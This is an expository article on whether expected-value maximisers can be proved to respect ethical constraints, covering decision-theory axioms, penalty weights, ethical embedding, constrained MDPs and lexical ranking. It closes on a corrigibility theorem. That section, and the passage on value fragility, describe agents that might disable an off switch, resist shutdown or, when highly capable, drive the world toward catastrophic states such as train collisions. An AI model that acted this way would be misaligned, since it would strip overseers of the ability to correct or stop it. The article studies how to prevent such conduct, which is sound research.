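# Can an expected-value maximiser be proved to adopt ethical constraints?

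## What the question asks and what a theorem would have to show

An expected-value maximiser is an agent that picks the action whose payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest sum. Economists model buyers and firms this way, and computer scientists write programs that approximate it. Such an agent looks hard to reconcile with ethics because it seems bound to break any rule if the payoff for doing so is large enough. Researchers in several fields have tried to prove that, under stated conditions or in some limit, a maximiser chooses only permitted actions. They disagree about where the ethics should come from. Some add a penalty to the payoff, some rank ethics above every other goal, and others derive it from the agent's own interest or from what the agent can learn from people. No single theorem is generally accepted.

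### Expected value and the theorem behind it

Suppose a program that books freight can either fill in a customs form honestly, for a certain payoff of 8, or forge it. Forging yields 12 if no inspector checks the form and −20 if one does. When inspectors check one form in ten, the expected value of forging is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 8.8, so a program that maximises expected value forges the form. When they check one in five, the expected value of forging falls to 5.6, so the program fills in the form honestly. The switch comes at one form in eight, where the program is indifferent between the two actions.

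"Payoff" here means the number the agent maximises in expectation, which other writers call utility or reward. It may combine a task value, which measures success at the job, with an ethical term that rewards permitted conduct or penalises forbidden conduct. The freight program's payoff contains only a task value. The program is honest at the higher inspection rate because forgery then has a lower expected payoff than honesty.

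The usual reason for modelling an agent as a maximiser is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
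- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

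The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. In its example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must score 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, because only the relative distances between scores matter. Whether a penalty of 1,000 for lying is large therefore depends on the scale of everything else in the payoff.

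The theorem constrains the form of preferences and leaves their content almost entirely open. An agent can satisfy the axioms whether it prefers to deceive more people or fewer. The theorem doesn't favour selfishness either, because the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent lied to bring it about, and the agent can score that outcome as low as it likes. Continuity is the only axiom that rules out some ethical views. It implies that an agent will risk any outcome, however bad, if the chance of it is small enough and the alternative prize is better than what the agent has. For example, many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but they will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Someone who holds that no gain can justify any risk of killing an innocent person must reject Continuity.

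The theorem also does not prove that any sufficiently advanced agent will be a maximiser, though writers on AI safety have often cited it as proof, on the grounds that other agents would end up with less than they could have had. EJT replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem contains nothing about losses or exploitation. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. This gap in its preferences violates Completeness, but EJT argues that such an agent can avoid sure losses by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* instead derives maximisation, with further scores to break ties, from the assumptions that an agent's choice depends only on the lotteries its actions lead to and that the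 agent would choose a successor who acts as it would. This result also does not determine what the scores are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four serious challenges to it, including unbounded value. So a proof about maximisers applies only to agents that are maximisers, and it would not show whether future machines will be.

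### Agents that act over time

The freight program chose once. For agents that go on choosing, the standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, a payoff for every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a payoff for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. The maximiser looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

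r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the payoff now, r₁ the payoff one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a payoff ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

What happens next in the model depends only on the present state and action. So if the agent made a promise last week, the state has to record it. Otherwise, no policy in the model can have the agent deliberately keep the promise.

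Suppose now that forging a form yields 12 today but permanently loses the freight program its licence, while honesty yields 8 every day. With a discount factor of γ, the honest policy is worth 8/(1 − γ), which exceeds 12 whenever γ is above 1/3. A program that gives enough weight to future rewards is therefore honest, and one that gives them very little weight forges, but neither has an ethical term in its objective.

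### Constraints and preferences

An ethical constraint rules an act out, whereas an ethical preference only gives the act a negative value to be weighed against other considerations. The two usually lead to the same choice, but they differ in a case from Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights*, in which a town sheriff can prevent a riot that would kill ten people by executing one innocent person. An agent that merely counts innocent deaths as very bad carries out the execution. Giving each death more weight doesn't change its decision, because the ten deaths in the riot gain weight too. The philosopher Robert Nozick holds that rights are "side-constraints", which limit what anyone may do and are not goals to promote. An agent that instead tried to minimise violations of rights would still violate one person's rights to prevent several comparable violations by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia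 of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism of rights" for this position.

In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore defines a moral view as containing a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits the act even when committing it would stop two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. He thinks constraints are compatible with maximising, and that they fit better in a theory that ranks outcomes relative to the agent, so that my killing someone can rank lower, for me, than two killings by strangers. Risk complicates any such theory, because nearly every act has some small chance of killing an innocent person, and an agent that refused all such acts could do almost nothing. A theorem about constraints therefore has to specify which acts the constraints forbid, such as those certain to do harm or those whose risk exceeds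 some level.

Engineers face the same distinction when they choose between two kinds of optimisation problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, contrast a constrained problem, which rules out any solution that breaks a requirement, however well it scores, with a penalised one, where the designer multiplies the restricted quantity by a fixed weight and adds it to the quantity being minimised. In their example the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is one half, the constrained answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. No weight gives this answer in the penalised problem. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which respects the limit but raises cos x to 1.

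The heavy weight gives up performance that the rule would have allowed, but someone who cares only about permitted conduct could accept it, since x = 0 breaks no rule. An agent that never acts may be permissible too, so a proof of good conduct is more useful if it also gives some assurance that the agent still does its job.

### Four meanings of "in the limit"

Many of the results hold only in a limit, and the phrase covers at least four different things.

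The first candidate is the ethical weight λ, by which the designer multiplies the ethical term before adding it to the task value. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the quadratic penalty method, which replaces a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones with increasing penalties. Any limit point of their solutions solves the constrained problem, but the solutions themselves may all break the constraint. For example, an agent that should keep x at zero but maximises x − λx² chooses x = 1/(2λ), which gets closer to zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

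A policy is Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such a policy is appealing because a lower discount factor may favour one that finishes sooner but succeeds less often. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that every finite problem has a Blackwell optimal policy, and that the discount factors divide into finitely many segments with an optimal policy for each. The freight program that stands to lose its licence has two segments, which meet at 1/3, and honesty is optimal at every discount factor above that. This result depends on the payoff, however. If the program could forge without losing its licence, forging would pay 12 a day against 8 for honesty,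 and would be optimal at every discount factor.

Some results let time or data go to infinity. Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns the value of its actions from trial and error, finds an optimal policy for any finite Markov decision process if it can explore forever, though again the policy is optimal for the payoff supplied. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives a long-run result about programs that design their successors. If the programs' fitness settles at a single level, expected utility settles too, provided that average utility is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. Without the bound, a small chance of one catastrophic program can pull expected utility down indefinitely.

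Last, optimising power can go to infinity. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely. An optimiser starts with a probability distribution over states of the world and a value function to pursue. At zero power, it leaves the distribution unchanged. As its power k grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers on states where the value function is close to its maximum. One such optimiser multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kv), where v is the state's value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

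In their railway example, an agent sets two switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. The agent assigns the same values, except that it scores the collision at 1. If all four states start out equally likely, the formula puts the probability of a collision at 25% when k is 0, about 70% when k is 10, and above 99.99% when k is 100. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, an error about a single state is enough to allow this kind of collapse.

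A theorem about one of these limits doesn't guarantee anything about the others. Suppose a forbidden act gives an agent of power k a payoff of k, minus the ethical weight λ. For an agent of fixed power, any weight above k deters the act, so a theorem in which the weight goes to infinity is true. The corresponding theorem for power is false, because at any fixed weight, every agent with power above λ commits the act. This example depends on unbounded gains, which is one reason people argue so much about bounded payoffs, meaning those that always stay within a fixed finite range.

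### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent agent to see what is right and do it. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant agent might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on one island.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, not rationality in any richer sense. His thesis could therefore hold even if there were moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a superb planner might lack the faculty needed for that understanding. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His claim is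 only about logical possibility, and he notes that giving a superintelligent machine a goal that respects human beings might be hard in practice.

The orthogonality thesis does not rule out a proof that an expected-value maximiser will adopt ethical constraints. If designers choose the payoff, such a proof is compatible with the thesis, because they are picking one of many possible combinations of intelligence and goal. A proof that reason alone leads to ethics would have to rebut the thesis. A proof based on self-interest would not, because the thesis concerns final goals rather than conduct, and an agent with no moral goal may still behave well as long as doing so benefits it.

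### Three grades of success

A sound proof can show much less than its title suggests, so it helps to separate three kinds of success. A result has *conditional* success if the agent behaves permissibly under conditions stated in the theorem, such as a heavy enough ethical weight or frequent enough inspections. It has *any-power* success if the agent behaves permissibly however capable it becomes. It has *unwritten* success if the agent behaves permissibly even though nobody wrote the ethics into its payoff. A theorem that achieved all three for every possible payoff would leave the orthogonality thesis with little practical importance.

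A program can have any-power success or unwritten success without the other. When inspectors check one form in five, the freight program is honest even though its payoff has no term for honesty, so its success is unwritten. It is not any-power success, because a program skilful enough to push its chance of detection below one in eight would go back to forging. A program that loses 1,000 for every forgery, detected or not, has any-power success if no forgery can ever bring in more than 100, since no increase in skill would make forging worthwhile. That success is not unwritten, because the designers put the penalty for forgery in the payoff.

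## Adding an ethical penalty to the payoff

The simplest way to make a maximiser follow ethical rules is to penalise violations in its payoff. The designer keeps the task value unchanged, adds an ethical term multiplied by an ethical weight λ, and has the agent maximise the total. If λ is large enough, breaking a rule never gives the agent a higher total than following it.

Adding an ethical penalty still leaves a single payoff, so any ordinary method of planning or learning can maximise it, and the agent needs no separate moral machinery. *A fungibility theorem*, an online essay that restates a theorem of Stuart Armstrong's, also supports combining values in this way. It recommends that an agent with several values maximise the expected value of a weighted sum of them. If the agent can toss coins to choose between policies, the combinations of expected values it can achieve form a convex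 set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. In such a set, an agent whose choice maximises no weighted sum could do better on all its values at once. But the argument doesn't determine the weights, so it allows an ethical weight close to zero.

### The elementary theorem

How heavy must the weight be? Let T(a) be the expected task value of an action a, and E(a) its expected ethical term. The agent picks an action with the highest T(a) + λE(a). Assume three things:

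- Range: the task values of any two actions differ by at most R.
- Gap: for every forbidden action f there is a permitted action g with E(g) ≥ E(f) + δ, where δ is a fixed positive number.
- Attainment: some action has the highest payoff.

Then for any ethical weight above R/δ, the agent chooses a permitted action.

To prove it, suppose that a forbidden action f has the highest payoff. The gap assumption supplies a permitted action g that beats f by at least δ on the ethical term. Switching from f to g changes the payoff by

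[T(g) − T(f)] + λ[E(g) − E(f)] ≥ −R + λδ > 0.

The range assumption limits the loss in the first bracket to R. The gap assumption makes the second bracket at least δ, and the weight λ is large enough that λδ exceeds R. So g has a higher payoff than f, which contradicts the supposition. The attainment assumption guarantees that some action has the highest payoff. That action must be permitted, since no forbidden action has the highest payoff.

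No smaller weight works in general. An agent might have only two options, a permitted action with task value 0 and a forbidden action with task value R that scores δ lower on the ethical term. It is then indifferent between them if the weight is R/δ, and chooses the forbidden action if the weight is lower. If task values are unbounded, there may be no weight large enough to rule out forbidden actions.

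The gap assumption can fail when violations can be arbitrarily small. Take the agent from the previous section that should keep x at zero but maximises x − λx², and suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1. Every positive x is forbidden, but its ethical shortfall is only x², so no fixed δ exists and the agent chooses a positive x however large λ is. A flat penalty of λ for any positive x restores the gap, and every weight above 1 then keeps the agent at zero. A penalty of λx also works at any weight above 1, although it has no gap either, because the gain from a violation shrinks in proportion to the shortfall. The gap assumption is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The underlying requirement is that the gain from breaking the rule, divided by the ethical shortfall, stays below some ceiling.

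The attainment assumption matters less, because the proof shows that every forbidden action falls at least λδ − R short of some permitted one. An agent that gets closer than that to the best achievable payoff is therefore choosing a permitted action. A weight well above the threshold protects against imprecise optimisation, but much less against moral error. If the agent's estimate of the ethical term can be wrong by up to e for each action, the gap it perceives may shrink to δ − 2e, and the required weight rises to R/(δ − 2e). Once e reaches half of δ, no weight is guaranteed to be enough.

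The proof doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, which is probably its main strength. Given the same list of actions, a better maximiser follows the constraints more reliably. Cleverness becomes a problem when the agent discovers new actions, because these can raise R or shrink δ after the designer has fixed the weight.

### Break-even weights

Suppose an agent can choose between a permitted act, which has task value 10 and does no harm, and a forbidden act, which has task value 100 and causes one unit of harm with probability p. The forbidden act's ethical term is then −p. If that term has weight λ, the forbidden act has a payoff of 100 − λp and the permitted act has a payoff of 10, so the agent prefers the permitted act only when λ is greater than 90/p.

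| Probability of harm | Break-even ethical weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 |
| One in a million | 90,000,000 |

In the theorem's notation, R is 90 and δ is p. At a fixed weight λ, the same formula gives a break-even probability of 90/λ, and the agent accepts any smaller risk. With a weight of 9,000, an act with a 0.5% chance of harm has an expected penalty of 45, which leaves a net payoff of 55, so the agent does it.

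Whether that is a failure depends on what the rule forbids. If the rule bans every risk, however small, the gap disappears and no finite weight can enforce the rule. This is why people who want to forbid small risks outright use a priority ranking instead. If the rule bans only risks of 1% or more, and a harmless alternative is always available, the gap is 0.01 and any weight above 9,000 is enough.

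Suppose, though, that the safest alternative carries a risk of 0.9%. It is permitted, but its risk is only 0.001 below 1%, so the theorem requires a weight above 90,000. An agent with that weight will give up 90 units of task value to reduce the probability of harm by 0.001. It will also reject a permitted act with a task value of 100 and a risk of 0.5% in favour of a harmless one worth 10. The theorem guarantees that the agent will choose a permitted act, but the agent may reject another permitted act that most people would prefer.

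### Ethical embedding

An agent that acts over time chooses between policies, and its designer rarely knows R or δ beforehand. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that a sufficient weight exists and gives an algorithm for finding it, a procedure called ethical embedding.

Their model is a Markov decision process with three payoffs at every step. One is the agent's individual objective, which is the task value. A normative payoff, always zero or negative, punishes breaches of moral requirements, and an evaluative payoff, always zero or positive, rewards praiseworthy acts. They then define two sorts of policy:

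- An *ethical* policy achieves the highest expected normative total that any policy can achieve, and also the highest expected evaluative total.
- An *ethical-optimal* policy has the highest expected task value of all the ethical policies.

The theorem's only condition is that at least one ethical policy exists. If one does, there is an ethical weight for which every policy that maximises task value plus weighted ethical terms is ethical-optimal.

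Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare their condition to the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it requires more than the ability to obey the rules, because a single policy must maximise both ethical payoffs. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. It should not knock anyone into the dangerous water, and it should rescue anyone who falls in. If a person on the bridge stands between the robot and someone drowning, the policy with the fewest collisions may not be the one with the most rescues. The robot would then have no ethical policy in the formal sense, and the theorem would not apply. Dargasz's robot instead uses feedback from a moral judge to learn which duties take priority.

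A designer can check for such conflicts by solving the problem twice, once for each ethical payoff alone. An ethical policy exists if every state has an action that is optimal for both payoffs. The definition is also lenient, because when every available policy breaks some norm, the one with the smallest expected punishment still counts as ethical.

The proof is the elementary argument, except that the gap δ follows from finiteness and need not be assumed. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that never randomise. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰, just over a million. Every unethical policy among them has a positive ethical shortfall in at least one state, and the smallest of these finitely many positive shortfalls is δ, which is therefore positive too. The companion paper, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective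 Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in full how to raise the weight until every unethical policy loses to an ethical one. Randomised policies don't change the result, because each is worth no more than the best of the deterministic policies it mixes. With infinitely many states or actions, though, the shortfalls could shrink towards zero, and the proof would fail.

This result is stronger than the elementary theorem in one way, because it also guarantees that the agent does its task as well as any ethical policy can. All ethical policies score the same on the ethical terms, whatever the weight, so the agent chooses among them by task value.

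The algorithm is easiest to picture as a graph. Plot each policy's payoff against the ethical weight, and you get a straight line that starts at the policy's task value and has its ethical value as its slope. The ethical-optimal policy has the steepest slope, so it ends up on top however low it starts. The algorithm finds the policies whose lines are highest at some weight, picks out the steepest, and computes where it overtakes its last rival. If the winner has task value T* and ethical value E*, and the runner-up on ethical value has T′ and E′, the smallest sufficient weight is anything just above

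(T′ − T*) / (E* − E′).

When the agent can start in several states, the weight must be large enough for each of them. Finding the lines takes most of the computing time, on the order of n log n times as long as solving an ordinary decision problem, where n is the number of policies that are best at some weight.

### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues try the algorithm on a small grid where a piece of garbage blocks the agent's path. The agent earns 20 at its goal and loses 1 for every step spent elsewhere. It gains 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies are best at some weight:

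| What the agent does with the garbage | Task value | Normative value | Evaluative value | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws it at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Keeps it away from the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The break-even points follow from the table. Throwing the garbage is worth 4.67 − 10λ, which equals 2.27 when λ is 0.24, and using the bin is worth 0.59 + 2.4λ, which equals 2.27 when λ is 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set λ at 0.71, and an agent trained by Q-learning learned to use the bin. The companion paper uses a slightly different version of the game, in which the lower break-even point is 0.52 and the upper one is still 0.7. In that version, the agent settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 practice runs.

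For these three policies, the elementary theorem requires a much larger weight than they need. Task values span 4.08 and the smallest shortfall is 2.4, so the theorem requires a weight above 4.08/2.4 = 1.7. This threshold is high because it also covers cases where the policy with the most to gain has the smallest shortfall, which isn't true here.

The game also shows how demanding the definition of "ethical" is. An agent with a weight of 0.5 harms nobody and breaks no norm, yet its policy counts as unethical because it leaves the garbage out of the bin. Many people would call that conduct permissible, though not admirable. Switching to the policy that uses the bin reduces the agent's remaining task value by about three quarters. A designer who cared only about the norm could set the weight just above 0.24.

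### Several norms, several values, several agents

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the embedding theorem with one ethical payoff instead of two. Most of the later work adds complications. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to agents that must respect several moral values at once, and measure how the computation it requires changes as the number of values grows. What the agent learns depends on how the designer orders the values, which is a moral question the theorem leaves to people.

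Other researchers start from individual norms. Neufeld (2026) describes a "normative restraining bolt", which pairs a formal description of each violation with a numerical punishment. The descriptions use a temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, so they can cover norms such as returning what one has borrowed, where compliance can't be judged from the present moment alone. Early versions set the punishments by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective and have an algorithm choose the weights. They prove that an agent minimises violations over time if it learns optimal behaviour and the norms do not conflict, according to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025).

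*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) offers an approximate algorithm for settings with several learning agents. A related paper, *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, uses deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate values that the original method computes exactly. Most real applications will also need approximation, because few have a list of policies short enough to search, and the exact guarantee depended on that search.

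### When the rule is a budget

Some rules allow a certain amount of harm, such as a rule that a factory must keep its average emissions below a limit. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected task value subject to a limit on some other expected total. As in the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues, there may be no fixed penalty weight that gives the constrained answer. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small counterexample to the belief that the right weight is always enough, which it calls the "scalarization fallacy".

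An agent starts on the left with some probability, say 3/4, and otherwise on the right. Only the next payoff counts. If it starts on the right, it scores 1 on both the task and the ethical term whatever it does. If it starts on the left, it can stay and score 0 on both, or move right and score 1 on the task but −1 on the ethical term. Its expected score on the ethical term must not fall below zero.

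An agent that always moves has an expected ethical term of −0.5, which breaks the rule. One that always stays complies, with an expected task value of 0.25. The best policy that complies is to move one time in three, which meets the rule exactly and has an expected task value of 0.5, twice that of always staying. No weight λ on the ethical term makes this policy the only optimal one. Moving has a payoff of 1 − λ and staying has a payoff of 0, so the agent always moves when λ is below 1 and always stays when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, it is indifferent between all mixtures of moving and staying, including those that break the rule.

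The embedding theorem still holds because ethical embedding seeks the highest ethical value available, which some deterministic policy always reaches, and a heavy enough weight will push the agent there. Under a budget, the target is a point partway along, and the best policy may be a mixture that a weight cannot pick out. A penalty therefore suits a rule against lying better than a quota of lies. One may also doubt that a moral agent should decide at random whether to use up its quota, and Szepesvári notes that randomised decisions raise problems of accountability in practice. But if only deterministic policies are allowed, checking whether any of them meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

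Szepesvári proposes a partial fix, in which the penalty's weight keeps changing during learning, rising while the agent violates the limit and falling otherwise. The weight has to adjust faster than the policy. In a one-state simulation where the weight adjusted more slowly, the policy kept swinging between its extremes.

The other response is to keep ethics as a constraint. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein object that adjusting the payoff ad hoc to include ethics often makes behaviour unpredictable. Their system instead maximises task value over only the policies that satisfy a moral principle, and they call the resulting loss the price of morality. Their simulated library robot takes a longer route to avoid disturbing people, with a price of morality of 15.2%. Their objection is fair when the ethical weights are picked by feel, but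 weaker when a weight is computed from the full list of policies, as in the civility game.

### A threshold for budgets

A penalty can still enforce a limit on total cost if the agent keeps track of the cost so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds this running total to the state and penalises only runs that exceed the limit c. The penalty is λD, where D is the run's total cost.

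Their theorem gives an explicit sufficient weight. Let Ψ* be the best expected task value with no constraint, and Ψ the best expected task value for an agent that never goes over budget on any run. The expected cost of any policy splits into the part from runs within budget and the part from runs over budget. Let φ be c minus the largest value that the within-budget part can take under any policy. Then any weight of at least

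(Ψ* − Ψ) / φ

makes every optimal policy keep its expected cost within c.

The agent could choose the best policy that never goes over budget and get Ψ with no penalty, so its optimal policy must be worth at least Ψ after penalties. The optimal policy gets at most Ψ* before penalties, so its expected penalty is at most Ψ* − Ψ. The over-budget part of its expected cost is therefore at most (Ψ* − Ψ)/λ, which is no more than φ at the stated weight. The within-budget part is at most c − φ by the definition of φ, so the total expected cost is at most c.

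Like R/δ, the fraction divides a possible gain by a safety margin, and here too the margin can be zero. If some policy uses exactly c on every run, φ is zero and the formula gives no finite weight. The theorem also requires at least one policy that never goes over budget. It guarantees only that the agent complies, so the policy may be more cautious than the budget requires.

Jiang and colleagues have a similar result for limits on the chance of going over budget. A weight of (Ψ* − Ψ)/(αc) is enough to keep that chance at or below α. If the possible gain is 90, the budget is 1 and α is 1%, the weight is 9,000, as in the two-option example. If the weight is infinite, no run goes over budget. Their 2024 version of the work, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, points out that raising the penalty always eventually produces a compliant policy,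 which standard methods with adjustable weights do not ensure. When they train agents, they instead start with a high weight and cut it by 5% whenever the worst recent run stays within budget, so that the agent does not become too timid.

### Averages and worst cases

An ordinary penalty subtracts the same amount for the tenth violation as for the first, so an agent that commits one violation in each of ten episodes loses exactly as much as one that commits all ten in a single episode. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game where agents gain from misconduct. In one of their three dilemmas, killing harmless animals is the easy way to get food, though an agent can farm instead. In the other two, the agent can gain by cutting too much wood or by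 hunting down distant monsters.

They compared fixed penalties, a range of ethical weights, an adjustable weight tied to an average budget, and a rule applied to each episode separately. Under the per-episode rule, task value counts almost in full while the agent is within its budget of violations and for almost nothing once it exceeds that budget. The agent also sees its running totals, much as in the method of Jiang and colleagues.

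The four methods were indistinguishable on average task value and average violations, but they differed in the worst tenth of episodes. With average task value matched and a budget of one violation per episode, agents averaged 1.04 violations in those episodes when trained under the per-episode rule, 1.14 with the adjustable weight, and 2.20 with the fixed ethical weights.

Singh and colleagues also gave the running totals to agents with an ordinary weighted penalty, to test whether the extra information explained the difference. It did not, so the cause was the shape of the payoff. An agent under the per-episode rule still maximises expected value, but its ethical term depends on the whole episode, and no fixed penalty per violation can reproduce that.

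## Ranking ethics above every other goal

However heavy the penalty for breaking a rule, the agent will break it if the reward is large enough. Many people think that no reward can justify certain wrongs. They say, for example, that no amount of pleasure would justify killing an innocent person.

The formal version of this view gives ethics lexical priority, so no gain on a lower goal can outweigh any loss on a higher one. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. An agent with two goals calculates each action's expected ethical term E and expected task value T. It prefers the action with the higher E, and compares T only when E is equal. Longer rankings work the same way.

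### Why one number cannot express the ranking

Suppose the freight program ranks honesty above earnings and faces three possible outcomes. In the best, it fills in the form honestly and earns 12. In the middle one, it is honest and earns 8, and in the worst, it forges the form. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But if forgery scores −1 on the ethical term and honesty scores 0, a gamble with a chance q of forgery has an expected ethical term of −q, so the program prefers the middle outcome whenever q is above zero. When q is zero, the gamble is the best outcome, which the program prefers to the middle one. No gamble is exactly as good as the middle outcome, so the ranking violates Continuity.

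Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also implies that every expected-value maximiser satisfies all four axioms. This program violates one of them, so no assignment of single numbers to outcomes will make it an expected-value maximiser. It still satisfies the other three, and the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that such an agent acts as if it maximised an ordered list of expected values, where each value matters only when the earlier ones tie. A lexical agent can therefore be consistent, but it is a different kind of agent from the one the question asks about.

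Even without gambles, a single numerical score may not be able to represent this ranking. It can't if the ethical goal and the task goal can each take any value between 0 and 1. At each ethical level, the outcome with task value 1 must score higher than the outcome with task value 0, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different ethical levels can't overlap, because everything at a higher level must outscore everything at a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

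But if the agent has a finite list of options, a large enough weight on the ethical term can reproduce the ranking. Suppose every option has a 0%, 1% or 2% chance of a violation and a task value between 0 and 100. The smallest nonzero difference on the ethical term is 0.01, so any weight above 100/0.01 = 10,000 puts the options in exactly the lexical order. The embedding theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues depended on finiteness in the same way.

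The weighted agent imitates the lexical agent only while the list of options stays the same. If a new option has a task value of 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, its expected penalty at a weight of 10,001 is about 0.01, so the weighted agent prefers it to a harmless option worth 99. The lexical agent would choose the harmless option even if that option were worth nothing.

### Nayebi's corrigibility theorem

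The most detailed recent attempt to build a ranking out of weights concerns corrigibility, which means letting people correct an agent or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. They require an agent to shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off switch, not try to get the switch pressed, build only successors that are also corrigible, and otherwise pursue its task.

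The setting for the main theorem is a game with one round. An assistant has some action in mind. It can take the action at once, which disables the off switch, or it can propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the assistant off. It can also switch itself off. The assistant may send the person a message, and neither of them sees the full state of the world. Nayebi gives the assistant five separate utility components, in this order:

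| Component | How it scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 to 1 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change the assistant makes to the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 |
| U₄, caution | Minus the average change the assistant makes to a set of other measures | −1 to 0 |
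| U₅, task | The ordinary task value | −B to B |

The measures behind U₄ might include whether the power supply still works. For both U₂ and U₄, the baseline is what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. In the published version, Nayebi adds a measure that penalises any change to the assistant's own values.

The assistant maximises the expected value of α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. Nayebi calls this a lexicographic utility, but it is a weighted sum, so the assistant is an ordinary expected-value maximiser. The weights must be positive and fall from α₁ to α₅, and they must also satisfy three gap conditions:

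- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero caution penalty. The last condition is the R/δ condition from the elementary theorem, where the task range R is 2B and the smallest ethical shortfall δ is c. The weights need not be enormous. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions.

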